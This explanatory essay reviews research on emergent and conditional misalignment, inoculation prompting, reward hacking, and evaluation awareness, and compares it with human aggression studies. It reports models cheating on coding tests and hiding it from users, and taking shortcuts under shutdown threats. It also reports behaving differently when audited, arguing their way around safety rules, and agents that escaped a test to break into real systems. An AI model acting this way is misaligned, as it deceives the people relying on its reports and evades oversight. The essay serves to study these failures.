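Betley and colleagues suggested that the classroom request matters because it explains the assistant's behaviour without assuming bad intentions. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose 1 assistant in 100 is malicious, a malicious one puts flaws in half its programs, and a decent one does so by mistake in 1 program out of 100. After a single flawed program that nobody asked for, the probability that the assistant is malicious is

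(0.01 × 0.5) ÷ (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.34

Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that the assistant is malicious, and two flawed programs that users did not ask for raise it to 96%. The model would then predict malicious answers to questions about medicine or history as well. If users ask for the flawed code, malicious and benign assistants both supply it, so the probability stays at 1% after any number of examples.

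Training does not carry out this calculation explicitly, but Tan and colleagues found a way to test the idea. In their method, called inoculation prompting, they put a short instruction requesting or describing the unwanted behaviour before each training example, then leave it out when they test the model. In a simple demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered other questions in English, but often still in capitals.

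Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" when training on the insecure code almost eliminated the broad misbehaviour. The same instruction also worked on models trained to cheat on tasks, and on models trained to express odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on these tastes had also caused some misalignment.

Calling the assistant evil does not excuse its behaviour, just as a thief who tells himself that he is evil has not excused his theft. The instruction seems to affect the model because it accounts for the behaviour, whether or not it makes the behaviour acceptable, so the comparison with Sykes and Matza fails here.

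Tan and colleagues explain the effect in terms of surprise. If a model gives an insecure answer a probability of 0.01, the loss on that answer is 4.6, so training has a large error to correct. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.5, the loss is only 0.7, so there is less pressure to change the model's behavior everywhere. This is compatible with the explanation about character, since an insecure answer is less surprising from an assistant already described as malicious.

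An experiment with invented names supports both accounts. The researchers taught a small model that an assistant called Alice answers in German and one called Bob answers in Spanish, then trained it on more German answers. The model still answered in Spanish as Bob if the new training included the instruction "You are Alice", but switched to German if it included an ordinary instruction to be helpful. "You are Alice" did not prevent the switch in a model that had never learned who Alice was, so the instruction worked because of what the model associated with it.

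Meaning may not fully explain these results, though. Instructions containing the word "malicious" nearly eliminated the misalignment from insecure code, but "You are evil" helped much less. A liking for recorder solos also doesn't clearly imply anything about anyone's intentions. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model perceives malice in such answers, but their main evidence is that an instruction about malice helps.

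### When the reason comes back

A reason in the training prompt can also become a cue for bad behaviour. When Tan and colleagues told the classroom-trained models "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", the models gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time, even to questions unrelated to code. The same sentence had no such effect on the original model.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, measured this more thoroughly. They trained GPT-4.1 on the classroom data seven times, and the resulting models were almost never misaligned on the standard questions. When the question came with a note that the user was preparing materials for a class, the models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time on average. Asked about gender roles with this note, one model replied that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with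 or without the note. GPT-4o, the model in the original experiment, reached only 0.3%, so the effect varies a lot between models.

Inoculation prompts had the same weakness. In one experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same answer format as those examples. When the researchers added "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training examples, seven of ten models claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of answers. But across the nine models where inoculation had worked, the rate rose to nearly 100% when the prompt included that instruction again. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often led the models to claim to be Hitler.

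These models seem to have learned to behave badly in a particular kind of context. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brings back more of the suppressed behaviour when it produces activations closer to those from the original inoculation prompt. *Story Imprinting* gave a similar explanation for why a character's habit appears in a chat when the model's internal state resembles the one in the story.

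The cue can also be an answer format instead of a reason. Dubiński and colleagues also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o's rate on the standard questions was below 0.4%, but it rose to 22.3% when a prompt asked for answers formatted as Python code. This matters for developers because harmful examples in real training data are usually diluted in the same way. If rewritten pages have a similar effect, a model could be safe on ordinary questions but less safe on questions that resemble one of the explanations.

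The risk may be smaller in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own answers. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers that it had written itself, it gave misaligned answers to the inoculation prompt 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. It no longer gave any misaligned answers to harmless variations on the prompt.

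### Open models and a less tidy control

Much of the evidence for the classroom effect comes from OpenAI's models, which outsiders can fine-tune but not inspect. Schreiber and Goldstein compared training on insecure and secure code in 12 open models. Only two became misaligned in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others became misaligned in one of two runs. The misalignment appeared after the models had learned most of the coding task, so stopping training early avoided it while keeping an average of 93% of the coding skill. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models and found the two newest least susceptible, though the trend across all eight was not consistent. A small model that hardly becomes misaligned is a poor test of whether giving a reason can prevent misalignment.

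Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, ran into this problem with a 14-billion-parameter model. Models trained on the plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the classroom version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The classroom version was, if anything, worse. Each rate is based on 400 answers, so 1.8% means about seven of them. But both kinds of training raised the rate above zero, and the classroom reason clearly did not protect this model as it had protected GPT-4o.

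The reason did affect how training began. Nadaf calculated the first adjustment each dataset would make to the model's parameters, and how far it would push the model towards misaligned answers on other subjects. The plain version pushed harder on 69% of 75 groups of questions. The difference was only about 7% of the push the two datasets shared, which may be why it did not show up in the finished models' answers.

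Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, reported a much sharper contrast in a larger model. The two datasets contained the same code, but their learning signals were often unrelated or even opposed. However, he subtracted an average from the signals before comparing them. If that average covered both datasets, subtracting it would make the two groups of signals point in opposite directions even if they had been nearly identical. Nadaf's figures are therefore the better guide to the size of the difference.

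Giordani also offers a rival explanation for the misbehaviour. He thinks training on insecure code weakens the good behaviour that post-training added, so the model returns to how it behaved before. In one of his examples, the misaligned model assigned a murderous wish about the same probability as the version without post-training did. The classroom result doesn't settle which explanation is right, because helping a teacher is consistent with what post-training taught, and so should weaken it little, and also implies nothing bad about the assistant.

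Nadaf has more direct evidence that character is involved. He ran the same answers through a 14-billion-parameter model twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious, and recorded how the model's activations differed. Removing this difference throughout fine-tuning on bad advice lowered misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while adding it to the original model raised them to as high as 45.4%. The removal also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, so it may have done more than keep misalignment from spreading.

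### Telling the model in advance that cheating is fine

A developer can't put a reason beside every bad example a model will meet, so it would be useful to teach the reason beforehand. Researchers tried this in *Shallow Beliefs*, but it did not prevent broad misbehaviour. They first trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents, which said that reward hacking is acceptable because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses in their tests. They then used reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with faulty tests, which the model could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran.

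After reading the documents, the model defended reward hacking in debates and judged its own cheating more favourably. But once it had learned to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without reading the documents. The measure included scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for misconduct. Models given the reason in the training prompt, rather than in documents, scored about as low as models that never cheated.

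The researchers think training on documents can create a new association but does not easily break an old one. To test this, they trained the model on documents saying that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences. After the model learned to cheat, it justified its ethical choices by their consequences much more often. Its earlier training had not linked cheating to that view, but had presumably often linked cheating to bad character. The documents may even have strengthened the old link by mentioning cheating so often.

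This result comes from one model in one training environment, and a developer could use far more than the 200 million tokens in these documents. The benefit of giving the reason in the prompt is also uncertain, because *Shallow Beliefs* mentions a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. Still, the model's approval of an act in conversation poorly predicted how training on that act would change it.

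### Models that argue their way round a rule

None of these experiments tested whether models invent their own excuses. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow written rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for breaking that rule when a request contained a certain cue.

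The rules slowed this learning but did not prevent it. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of test requests with the cue, compared with 60% for the models that had learned the rules. By 120 steps, the rates were about the same. The second kind of reward, for cheating on programming tasks, also taught both kinds of model to cheat.

The models differed in their reasoning, the text a model writes before its answer. In the models that had learned the rules, the reasoning before 92% of harmful answers contained an argument that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. Many of these arguments would fit in the table of excuses. One model reasoned that a crime was "non-lethal", which is denial of injury, and another that the user was only asking for an analysis, which is euphemistic labelling.

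Sykes and Matza would have expected this pattern, because only someone who accepts a rule needs an excuse for breaking it. But the original model learned to give harmful answers just as often, mostly without excuses, so excuses were not necessary for the harm. They may not have caused it in the other models either. Although the excuse comes before the answer, the reward depended on the answer, and a model already inclined to answer could produce reasoning to match. Maruna and Copes described the same difficulty in telling whether offenders' excuses cause their crimes.

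Researchers can at least change a model's reasoning and see how its answers change. Khursheed and colleagues started the reasoning with a reminder of the rules, and the models still gave harmful answers far more often than before the reinforcement learning. They did not try removing the excuses, which would be a more direct test.

Khursheed and colleagues also varied the reasons the models learned for obeying the rules. One version gave no reason, another said the rules applied because the document assigned them, and a third derived them from American interests. The resulting models were about equally harmful and made excuses about equally often. However, the researchers taught each version to only one model, all from the same small original, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit from better reasons.

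## Do tests of aggression and of harmful dispositions measure what they claim?

Much of the laboratory evidence about violent games comes from measuring how loud a noise people choose to inflict on a stranger, while evidence about language models often comes from recording which of two written options a model picks. Researchers use these choices as substitutes for real violence and harmful AI behaviour, which they can't safely or ethically provoke.

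### Noise blasts and hot sauce

The noise-blast task, or competitive reaction time task, is the most common laboratory measure of aggression. *The Independent and Combined Roles of Attentional and Interpretative Biases* describes a typical version. Participants believe they are playing against someone on another computer. Before each round, they set the volume and length of a noise blast for the opponent, each on a scale from 1 to 10. When the letter X appears, they press the space bar as quickly as they can, and whoever is slower hears the other's blast. There is no opponent, and a program usually determines who wins each round and how much noise the participant receives. Researchers treat louder and longer blasts as more aggressive.

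In the hot-sauce task, researchers tell each participant that another person dislikes spicy food but will have to eat all the sauce the participant serves. The participant tastes a little to learn how hot it is, then spoons as much as they like into a cup. The researchers then weigh the cup, and nobody has to eat the sauce.

### What a loud blast might mean

By psychologists' usual definition, a loud blast of noise is aggressive only if the participant intends to harm the opponent. McCarthy and Elson point out in *A Conceptual Review of Lab-Based Aggression Paradigms* (2018) that laboratories can study only very mild harm, for legal and ethical reasons. According to *Measuring aggression in the lab is hard* (2016), most critics doubt either that the behaviour was harmful or that aggressive thoughts caused it.

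The loudest blast in one version of the test was 105 decibels, about as loud as a smoke alarm, which *Regulating Anger under Stress via Cognitive Reappraisal and Sadness* calls uncomfortable but not harmful. People may also choose a loud blast without wanting to hurt anyone. They might hope to distract the opponent and win the next round, discourage the opponent from sending loud blasts back, or return what they received. *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior* (Elson, Mohseni and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed one experiment and found that the opponent's previous settings explained about a third of the variation in participants' choices.

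Another problem, as with the Bobo doll, is that the tasks seem to permit aggression. A researcher who gives participants a way to blast a stranger with noise presumably expects them to use it, and nobody will punish them for doing so. Some versions have no silent setting, so even participants who don't want to be aggressive have to deliver some noise. *Hot Sauce, toy guns, and graffiti* (Ritter and Eslea, 2005) applied such criticisms from a 1996 review to newer tasks. In the hot sauce task, participants can serve almost no sauce, but the researcher still asks them to serve some.

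Defenders reply that laboratory tasks allow random assignment, and that provocation and alcohol increase aggression both in the laboratory and outside it. People with psychopathic or disagreeable personalities also tend to be more aggressive in the noise-blast task. These findings are evidence that the task measures something related to aggression, but they don't show that someone who chooses a volume of 9 is more likely to hit anyone than someone who chooses 6. Provocation would also lead to louder blasts if the task measured only payback. The review *Future Directions in Aggression Research* (2026) recommends virtual reality and other newer methods, but still lists the difficulty of applying laboratory findings to real situations as a limitation.

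### Two ways to score the same blasts

Suppose Anna plays a violent game, Ben plays a peaceful one, and each then sets the volume in five rounds.

| Player | Volume settings | Average | Settings of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10, 1, 9, 2, 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Ben | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 0 |

Ben scores as more aggressive because his average setting is higher, but counting high settings makes Anna the more aggressive of the two. Both scoring rules are reasonable, and researchers have used both. A researcher who calculates both scores and reports only one can reach either conclusion.

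Elson and colleagues found at least 13 published ways of scoring the task. Some researchers used only the first round, others averaged all 25, and others multiplied volume by length, or by the square root or logarithm of length. Elson's team applied these rules to data from three experiments. In one, 84 people played a shooting game with either grenades and gory deaths or a toy gun that fired tennis balls. Those who played the gory version chose more settings of 8 to 10, but also more settings of 1 to 3. Researchers could therefore use the same data to conclude that the violence increased aggression, decreased it or, by most of the other scores, had no effect. Even with two similar scores, the average volume after losing a round differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.045), but the average over all rounds did not (p = 0.074).

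Later research is more reassuring. *Analytic flexibility in laboratory aggression paradigms* (2019) cites a count of over 150 scoring methods, but found only modest differences when it used several of them to relate aggression to personality in 600 people. A researcher with a small sample and a result close to the significance threshold can still benefit from choosing the scoring method afterwards. In *The competitive reaction time task* (2019), Warburton and Bushman defend the flexibility because it lets researchers test different hypotheses. For example, only the first round measures aggression before the opponent has provoked the participant. This justifies having several scores, but not choosing among them after seeing the results. Preregistration would solve most of the problem. In *Toward a More Valid Assessment of Behavioral Aggression*, Lobbestael, Emmerling and colleagues also offer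 free software and a scoring method that they derived from data.

The noise-blast dispute suggests four checks for any test of a harmful disposition. The test should measure that disposition rather than, say, competitiveness, and researchers should score it in a standard way. The score should predict behaviour outside the test, and the people or models taking it should not be able to identify its purpose.

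### What models say and what they do

A model's answer to a hypothetical question can be a poor guide to what it does when it has a task to complete. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave each of seven models 200 workplace dilemmas. In one kind of dilemma, a model could mark a failing test as skipped so that the results appeared to show no failures. In another, it could quietly use computing capacity that another team had reserved.

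When the models answered as themselves, they chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 dilemmas. When the researchers told them to assume human impulses, such as stress and a drive for self-preservation, they chose it in 64 of 700. Almost all of those 64 answers came from DeepSeek and Qwen. Under these instructions, each step up in pressure, from no pressure to a threat of shutdown, raised the odds of a shortcut by 40%.

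In the three models that took any shortcuts, shortcut answers contained an average of 3.23 neutralization techniques, compared with 0.02 in honest answers. Of these shortcut answers, 98% denied responsibility, 94% claimed necessity, 44% put off dealing with the problem and 44% denied that anyone would be hurt. DeepSeek, for instance, described a day's delay for another team as minor compared with its own survival. But the researchers had told the models to imagine stress and a fight for survival, which practically supplies the first two excuses, and honest answers have little to excuse. The result shows that models can reproduce the ways people justify shortcuts, but not that the excuses led them to take any.

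In the second study, the models had to write code for 20 small tasks. As in the team-chat experiment that Ozer also led, one of the five tests contradicted the instructions. In one task, the code had to ignore punctuation when checking for palindromes, but one test passed only if the code rejected "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Cheating again meant editing the faulty test or writing code to pass it. The last two columns count episodes in which both AI judges agreed on what the agent knew and reported.

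| Model | Cheated, out of 120 episodes | Clearly explained the conflict | Knew about it but did not disclose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 | 32 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 | 98 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 and Kimi had never chosen a shortcut in the dilemmas, but they cheated in 86% and 69% of coding episodes, respectively. GPT-5.6 had given moral reasons in 88 of its 100 refusals under the human-impulse instruction. The dilemmas and the coding tasks involved different kinds of shortcut, so the comparison doesn't prove that the models acted against their stated choices. But it shows that a perfect score on the dilemmas is weak evidence that a model won't cheat at coding. The same doubt applies to other tests in which models choose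 between written options, including the one Tice and colleagues used to compare training texts.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) found a similar gap between preferences and effort. Seven models chose repeatedly between outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, and their choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to them predicted 94% of new choices. The researchers then offered to fund a high-ranked or low-ranked outcome if the model's essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for the high-ranked one 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers simply urged the models to try hard, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time, so they could detect extra effort.

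### Cheating or an unclear instruction?

The original coding instructions were ambiguous because they told agents to follow the specification but also said the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. Ozer and Nti ran 280 more episodes with all seven models, using instructions that gave the specification priority if a test contradicted it. These instructions told agents to leave that test failing and explain the conflict, and said that reporting it was acceptable. No agent cheated in these episodes. In the matching original episodes, the five models that had cheated did so 88% of the time.

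The addition settled which instruction took priority, but it also described the honest course of action and permitted it, much like adding a silent setting to the noise-blast task. The change suggests that the original test partly measured how models interpret conflicting instructions, rather than a disposition to cheat whatever the instructions say.

But ambiguity can't easily explain the concealment. In 97% of the cheating episodes, the agent noted the conflict in its reasoning, and in 34% it called its own solution a hack, hardcoding or cheating. Kimi nearly always told the user clearly what it had done, as an employee might after honestly misjudging which instruction came first. Gemini usually noted the conflict but didn't tell the user. A test that counts only cheating would treat the two models as similar and miss this difference, which matters a great deal to anyone relying on their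 reports.

Anthropic's blackmail scenarios raise a similar problem. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, note that the scenarios made a harmful act the only way for a model to preserve its goal. A model that chose that act might have been trying to protect itself, or it might just have been solving the problem it had been given.

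Scoring can also change the results of tests on models. Ozer and Nti had registered a keyword search for reports that disclosed the conflict, and it found 95 (20%) among the 467 cheating episodes. The AI judges found 259 (55%) that disclosed it at least partly, and 142 (30%) that explained it clearly. The researchers reported these differences openly and described the judges' scores as exploratory. Whether an agent had cheated was much less open to interpretation, because software checked the files and the code.

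### Is impatience a trait?

Ozer and Nti also gave the models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure impatience. People choose between money now and more money later, and psychologists use their choices to estimate a discount rate k. A reward of A dollars after D days is worth A ÷ (1 + kD) today. Someone who prefers $11 now to $30 in a week is very impatient, with a k of at least (30 ÷ 11 − 1) ÷ 7, or about 0.25. In people, k is fairly stable for at least a year, and some criminologists regard low self-control as a lasting trait that explains crime.

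Telling a model that it was under pressure raised k, the measure of impatience, 2.8-fold in a new conversation and 12.6-fold when the model had already completed the questionnaire once. Ozer and Nti infer that impatience in models is more like a passing state than a trait. They think a model treats the repeated question as a request for a different answer, much as the children in Bandura's experiments may have guessed what the adults wanted.

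This is a sensible reading of the questionnaire, but models may still have stable dispositions. The two Claude models never cheated at any level of pressure, and Gemini always did until the researchers clarified the instructions. The models differed consistently, although Gemini's change shows that the differences depend on the situation.

Pressure had an uncertain effect on cheating. In the preregistered analysis, it raised the odds of cheating by 76%, but the result was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. An exploratory analysis suggested that repeated failure and criticism increased cheating from 68% to 86%, while a threat of shutdown made no difference.

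### Models that know they are in a test

People who guess the purpose of an experiment may change their behaviour, as habitual players of violent games did when they thought researchers wanted to show that games are harmful. Language models can also guess the purpose of a test. During Ozer and Nti's pilot, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had access to notes from earlier conversations, asked whether the questions were connected to the researcher's paper on reward hacking. The researchers then stopped using accounts with memory.

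Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI studied this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions, and its rate of covert action in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often mentioned in their reasoning that the situation might be a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model thinks nobody is testing it.

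The coding study gives newer evidence that observation can affect a model's behaviour. When Ozer and Nti told agents that a human auditor would review every change, GPT-5.6 cheated in 75% of episodes instead of 97%, and Kimi in 43% instead of 95%. The cheating rates of DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini hardly changed. In episodes where DeepSeek and Qwen cheated, detection came up in their reasoning much more often after they were told about the auditor, so awareness doesn't always lead to better behaviour. These comparisons were exploratory, and a model told about an auditor may not suspect that it is being tested.

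Researchers can't reliably count how often models suspect they are being tested. In a sample of 141 answers to the dilemmas, a human coder found no sign of such suspicion, while the AI judges found signs in three to six. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

### Grading the evidence

Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as deception, reward hacking and self-preservation. Three of the researchers rated each study on whether it measured the intended property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its findings would generalise beyond the experiment. A study's evidence counted as "speculative" if any of these ratings was insufficient.

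No study got the top rating for generalising beyond the experiment. Uuk and colleagues judged the overall evidence for loss of control to be "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious limitations. The term is not an estimate of probability. All three raters have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, so they had no obvious motive to play the evidence down. They also favoured influential studies, which are more likely to report striking behaviour.

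The reviewers rated situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible" under their chosen rules. Stricter scoring would make it "highly implausible", and more generous scoring possibly "weakly plausible". A 2025 study by Needham and colleagues had reported that models can recognise tests, but the reviewers rated it as speculative, partly because a model might remember a public test from its training text. That is a fair objection to using such a study as evidence of self-knowledge, but a model that remembers a test may still behave differently in it, which is enough to distort the result. The review's search for studies ended in August 2025, a month before Apollo and OpenAI published theirs, and the models it covered are now old.

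### Lessons from a chimpanzee

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compares research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim, but concluded from video recordings that Nim was largely responding to his teachers' prompts and imitating their signs. Summerfield and colleagues think researchers on scheming risk the same mistakes, because they attribute human traits too readily, rely on anecdotes and lack a clear theory of what they are testing.

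The comparison with Nim is useful because a language model may also be responding to cues that experimenters give without noticing. Ozer and Nti's repeated questionnaire is a clear example. They also answer some of the criticism by registering predictions from named theories, counting behaviour across hundreds of episodes and adding a condition that tested a rival explanation. They claim only that models make choices and give excuses similar to people's, not that models feel temptation or stress. A coding agent's false report can harm the organisation using it whether or not the agent intended to deceive.

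Real incidents better answer the objection that harmful behaviour appears only in artificial scenarios. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation reached the public internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for ways to improve their scores. Ozer and Nti cite an investigation in which at least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with records of what they had done. The incident doesn't show what the agents intended, or how often others would do the same. But the break-in began in a test and affected real systems, so a model that believes it is being tested can still cause harm outside the test.

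## Where does the comparison between people and models fail?

Bandura's theory describes an observer who chooses where to look, forgets some of what happened, has a body to act with and needs a reason to act. A language model differs from this observer in all four ways, though some of the differences are smaller than one might expect.

### The four processes in a model

The simplest difference is that a model can't choose what to pay attention to during training. A child can look out of the car window and learn nothing about driving, but a model can't skip a page, because pretraining scores its prediction of every token. Some tokens still change the model more than others, since a surprising word produces a larger correction. Developers can also choose to leave text out of the scoring. In *Story Imprinting*, the training text included a user's request for a story, but the researchers scored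 only the model's predictions of the story. (Engineers call one component of these networks "attention", but it only weights earlier words during prediction.) An attractive hero may influence children partly by holding their attention, but a hero who influences a model must do so in some other way.

Retention depends on repetition in both people and models, but a model forgets only through further training. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) analyse a simple learner that counts its past rewards for following a rule and for finishing a task. Suppose people have rewarded it 100 times for following the rule, and a developer then rewards it only for finishing the task. After 25 rounds it breaks the rule 25 times in 125, or 20% of the time, and after 100 rounds it breaks the rule half the time. With 200 earlier rewards, it would take 200 rounds to reach half. But a learner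 that remembers only its last 50 experiences reaches half in 25 rounds, however long its earlier training lasted. Experiments with small neural networks in the same paper also suggest that memory matters, but Brennan and colleagues don't claim that commercial language models work this way.

Reproducing a behavior is much easier for a model than for a child, who may have watched adults drive but can't reach the pedals. Someone who reads about a fraudulent email still has to write one and send it. A model that continues a story about a fraudster may write the whole email as part of the story, and if it controls an email account, sending it takes one more line of text. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) points out that a user who has sent real money to a real bank account will find little comfort in learning that the chatbot was only playing a part.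 Describing an act is still different from doing it, since a model can write "she broke into the server in four minutes" without being able to break into anything.

The analogy is weakest for motivation. Bandura's children could remember the attack they had seen and still decide not to copy it. A model has no such choice during pretraining, because its task is to predict the next word, including in a description of an attack. A difference between what a model has learned and what it does appears only later, when a prompt or post-training makes some continuations more likely than others.

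Two of Bandura's three incentives also lack a clear counterpart in pretraining. A character's punishment is more text to predict, and the model has no disapproval of its own that could keep it from making a prediction. Models receive direct reward only during reinforcement learning. The learner in Brennan and colleagues' "socialization" process is rewarded for its own actions, so it is more like a child whose parents praise and scold her than a child watching a film.

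### Many voices, then mostly one

A child who watches Rocky attack Johnny has only her own point of view, whereas a pretrained model learns to continue Rocky's lines, Johnny's lines and a disapproving narrator's, and none of these voices is its own. Post-training then makes the assistant's voice the usual one. This is probably the deepest difference between the two kinds of learner, and researchers have described it in two related ways.

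Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot to an improvising actor who has not yet settled on a character. They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, while a chatbot just gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits those answers. If the player then regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, which shows that it had never settled on one. Shanahan and colleagues think character works the same way, with a conversation gradually narrowing down a range of possible speakers.

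On this account, a chatbot that makes threats has not revealed its true nature, because it has none. The example is persuasive for the systems they had in mind, but they acknowledge that a model that reasons privately before it answers could write down its chosen object at the start. They also wrote mainly about models without post-training, and warned that the distinction between the actor and the part might start to break down after reinforcement learning, which is now used heavily to train assistants.

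In the persona selection model, Marks and colleagues describe the assistant as having a more settled character, which post-training selects and refines. Some odd mistakes by models support this view. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Developers have no reason to reward such a claim, but it makes sense if the model builds the assistant partly from human characters.

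Studies of models' activations also support the idea. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examined 17 copies of the model OLMo-3 7B saved at different points in pretraining. Directions in the activations that correspond to four personas emerged early and stayed stable. Post-training therefore didn't have to create these directions, though this doesn't prove that the assistant is made from them.

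Other results suggest that post-training does more than choose a speaker, because the assistant's preferences can also affect what the model writes as the user. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to flip a coin. Heads meant the assistant would get a probability puzzle, which it likes, and tails meant it would be asked for a program to poison a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of this test, the same model before post-training typically gave the two outcomes nearly equal probability.

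Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, found that the default character also affects the other characters a model plays. They trained a small model to accept harmful requests, using no system prompt. When they added a system prompt telling it to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26.2% of them, whereas the original model accepted none. They then trained 120 models, one for each combination of four behaviours, 15 system prompts and two original models. The closer a prompt's activations were to the default character's, the more a behaviour learned under that prompt tended to spread to other prompts (r = 0.72 for one original model and 0.59 for the other).

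The assistant may not be a single character either. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) suggests that post-training assembles it from fragments of many speakers and that it inherits their values. *Story Imprinting* argues that a third-person story about a human gives a model no direct evidence about who the assistant is, yet such stories change the assistant's behaviour.

Marks and colleagues have an answer to most objections. When a model claims that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, they suggest that it is trying to play a competent person and failing. This may be right, but a theory is hard to refute if any inhuman behaviour can be explained as a poor performance. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) derives a prediction that is easier to refute. If post-training only selects and refines a character, researchers should be able to understand much of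 an assistant's behaviour by studying the model as it was before post-training.

A psychologist asks whether watching Rocky made a child more aggressive. Because of these differences, someone studying how depicted harm affects a model has to ask instead which characters the model now predicts will be aggressive, and whether the assistant is one of them.

### Exposure, childhood and the body

People largely choose what they watch, but a model does not choose its pretraining text. Findings about who seeks out violent media or befriends delinquents therefore have no counterpart in pretraining, although agents that search the web or read one another's work do make similar choices.

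A model also has no childhood in the usual sense. Children hear nursery rhymes years before they read court reports, and their brains and bodies change in the meantime. For a model, a single training batch may contain both kinds of text. Order can still matter. Tice and colleagues found that examples at the end of pretraining had the largest effect. Zhao and colleagues trained models to mention goblins under a particular system prompt, and measured how much more often goblins appeared under that prompt than under others. The difference was 63.5 percentage points, but it was only 4.8 in models that had already learned to mention goblins with no system prompt, because those models now mentioned them almost everywhere. Early training can thus change how widely a model applies later lessons, but this depends on what the developer did first and not on the model's age.

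A more obvious difference is that a model has no body. It can't mistake a racing heart for anger, as Tannenbaum and Zillmann thought viewers of violent films might, or wince at a victim's pain.

Models represent emotion in text. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that researchers could detect emotional content in models' activations as accurately before post-training as after it. Recognising that a passage is distressing is different from being distressed, but it may still affect behaviour. *Story Imprinting* cites research that derived emotion-related directions from stories about people and changed an assistant's preferences by adding those directions to its activations. A description of a victim's pain could therefore influence a model without anything like human empathy, and the effect may differ from the one seen in people.

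### Agents that choose whom to copy

An agent that can decide whether to watch others has some of what pretraining lacks. In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (September 2026) tested whether model agents benefit from this option. Ten agents played what amounts to 25 slot machines with different average payouts for 100 rounds. In each round, an agent could look at which machine one of its peers had just played and what it had won. Looking, thinking and playing shared a budget of 4,096 tokens. The table compares agents that could observe peers with agents that could not.

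| Model | Total reward | Reward per token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +1.5% | −30% |
| Ministral-3-14B | +4.0% | −42% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −20.7% | −52% |

Only GPT-OSS's loss of reward per token remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When Jha and colleagues compared groups that had used equal numbers of tokens, none of the models gained a clear advantage from observing peers. A simple algorithm with a rule for choosing whom to watch earned more than the same algorithm working alone, so it was possible to benefit from observation in this game.

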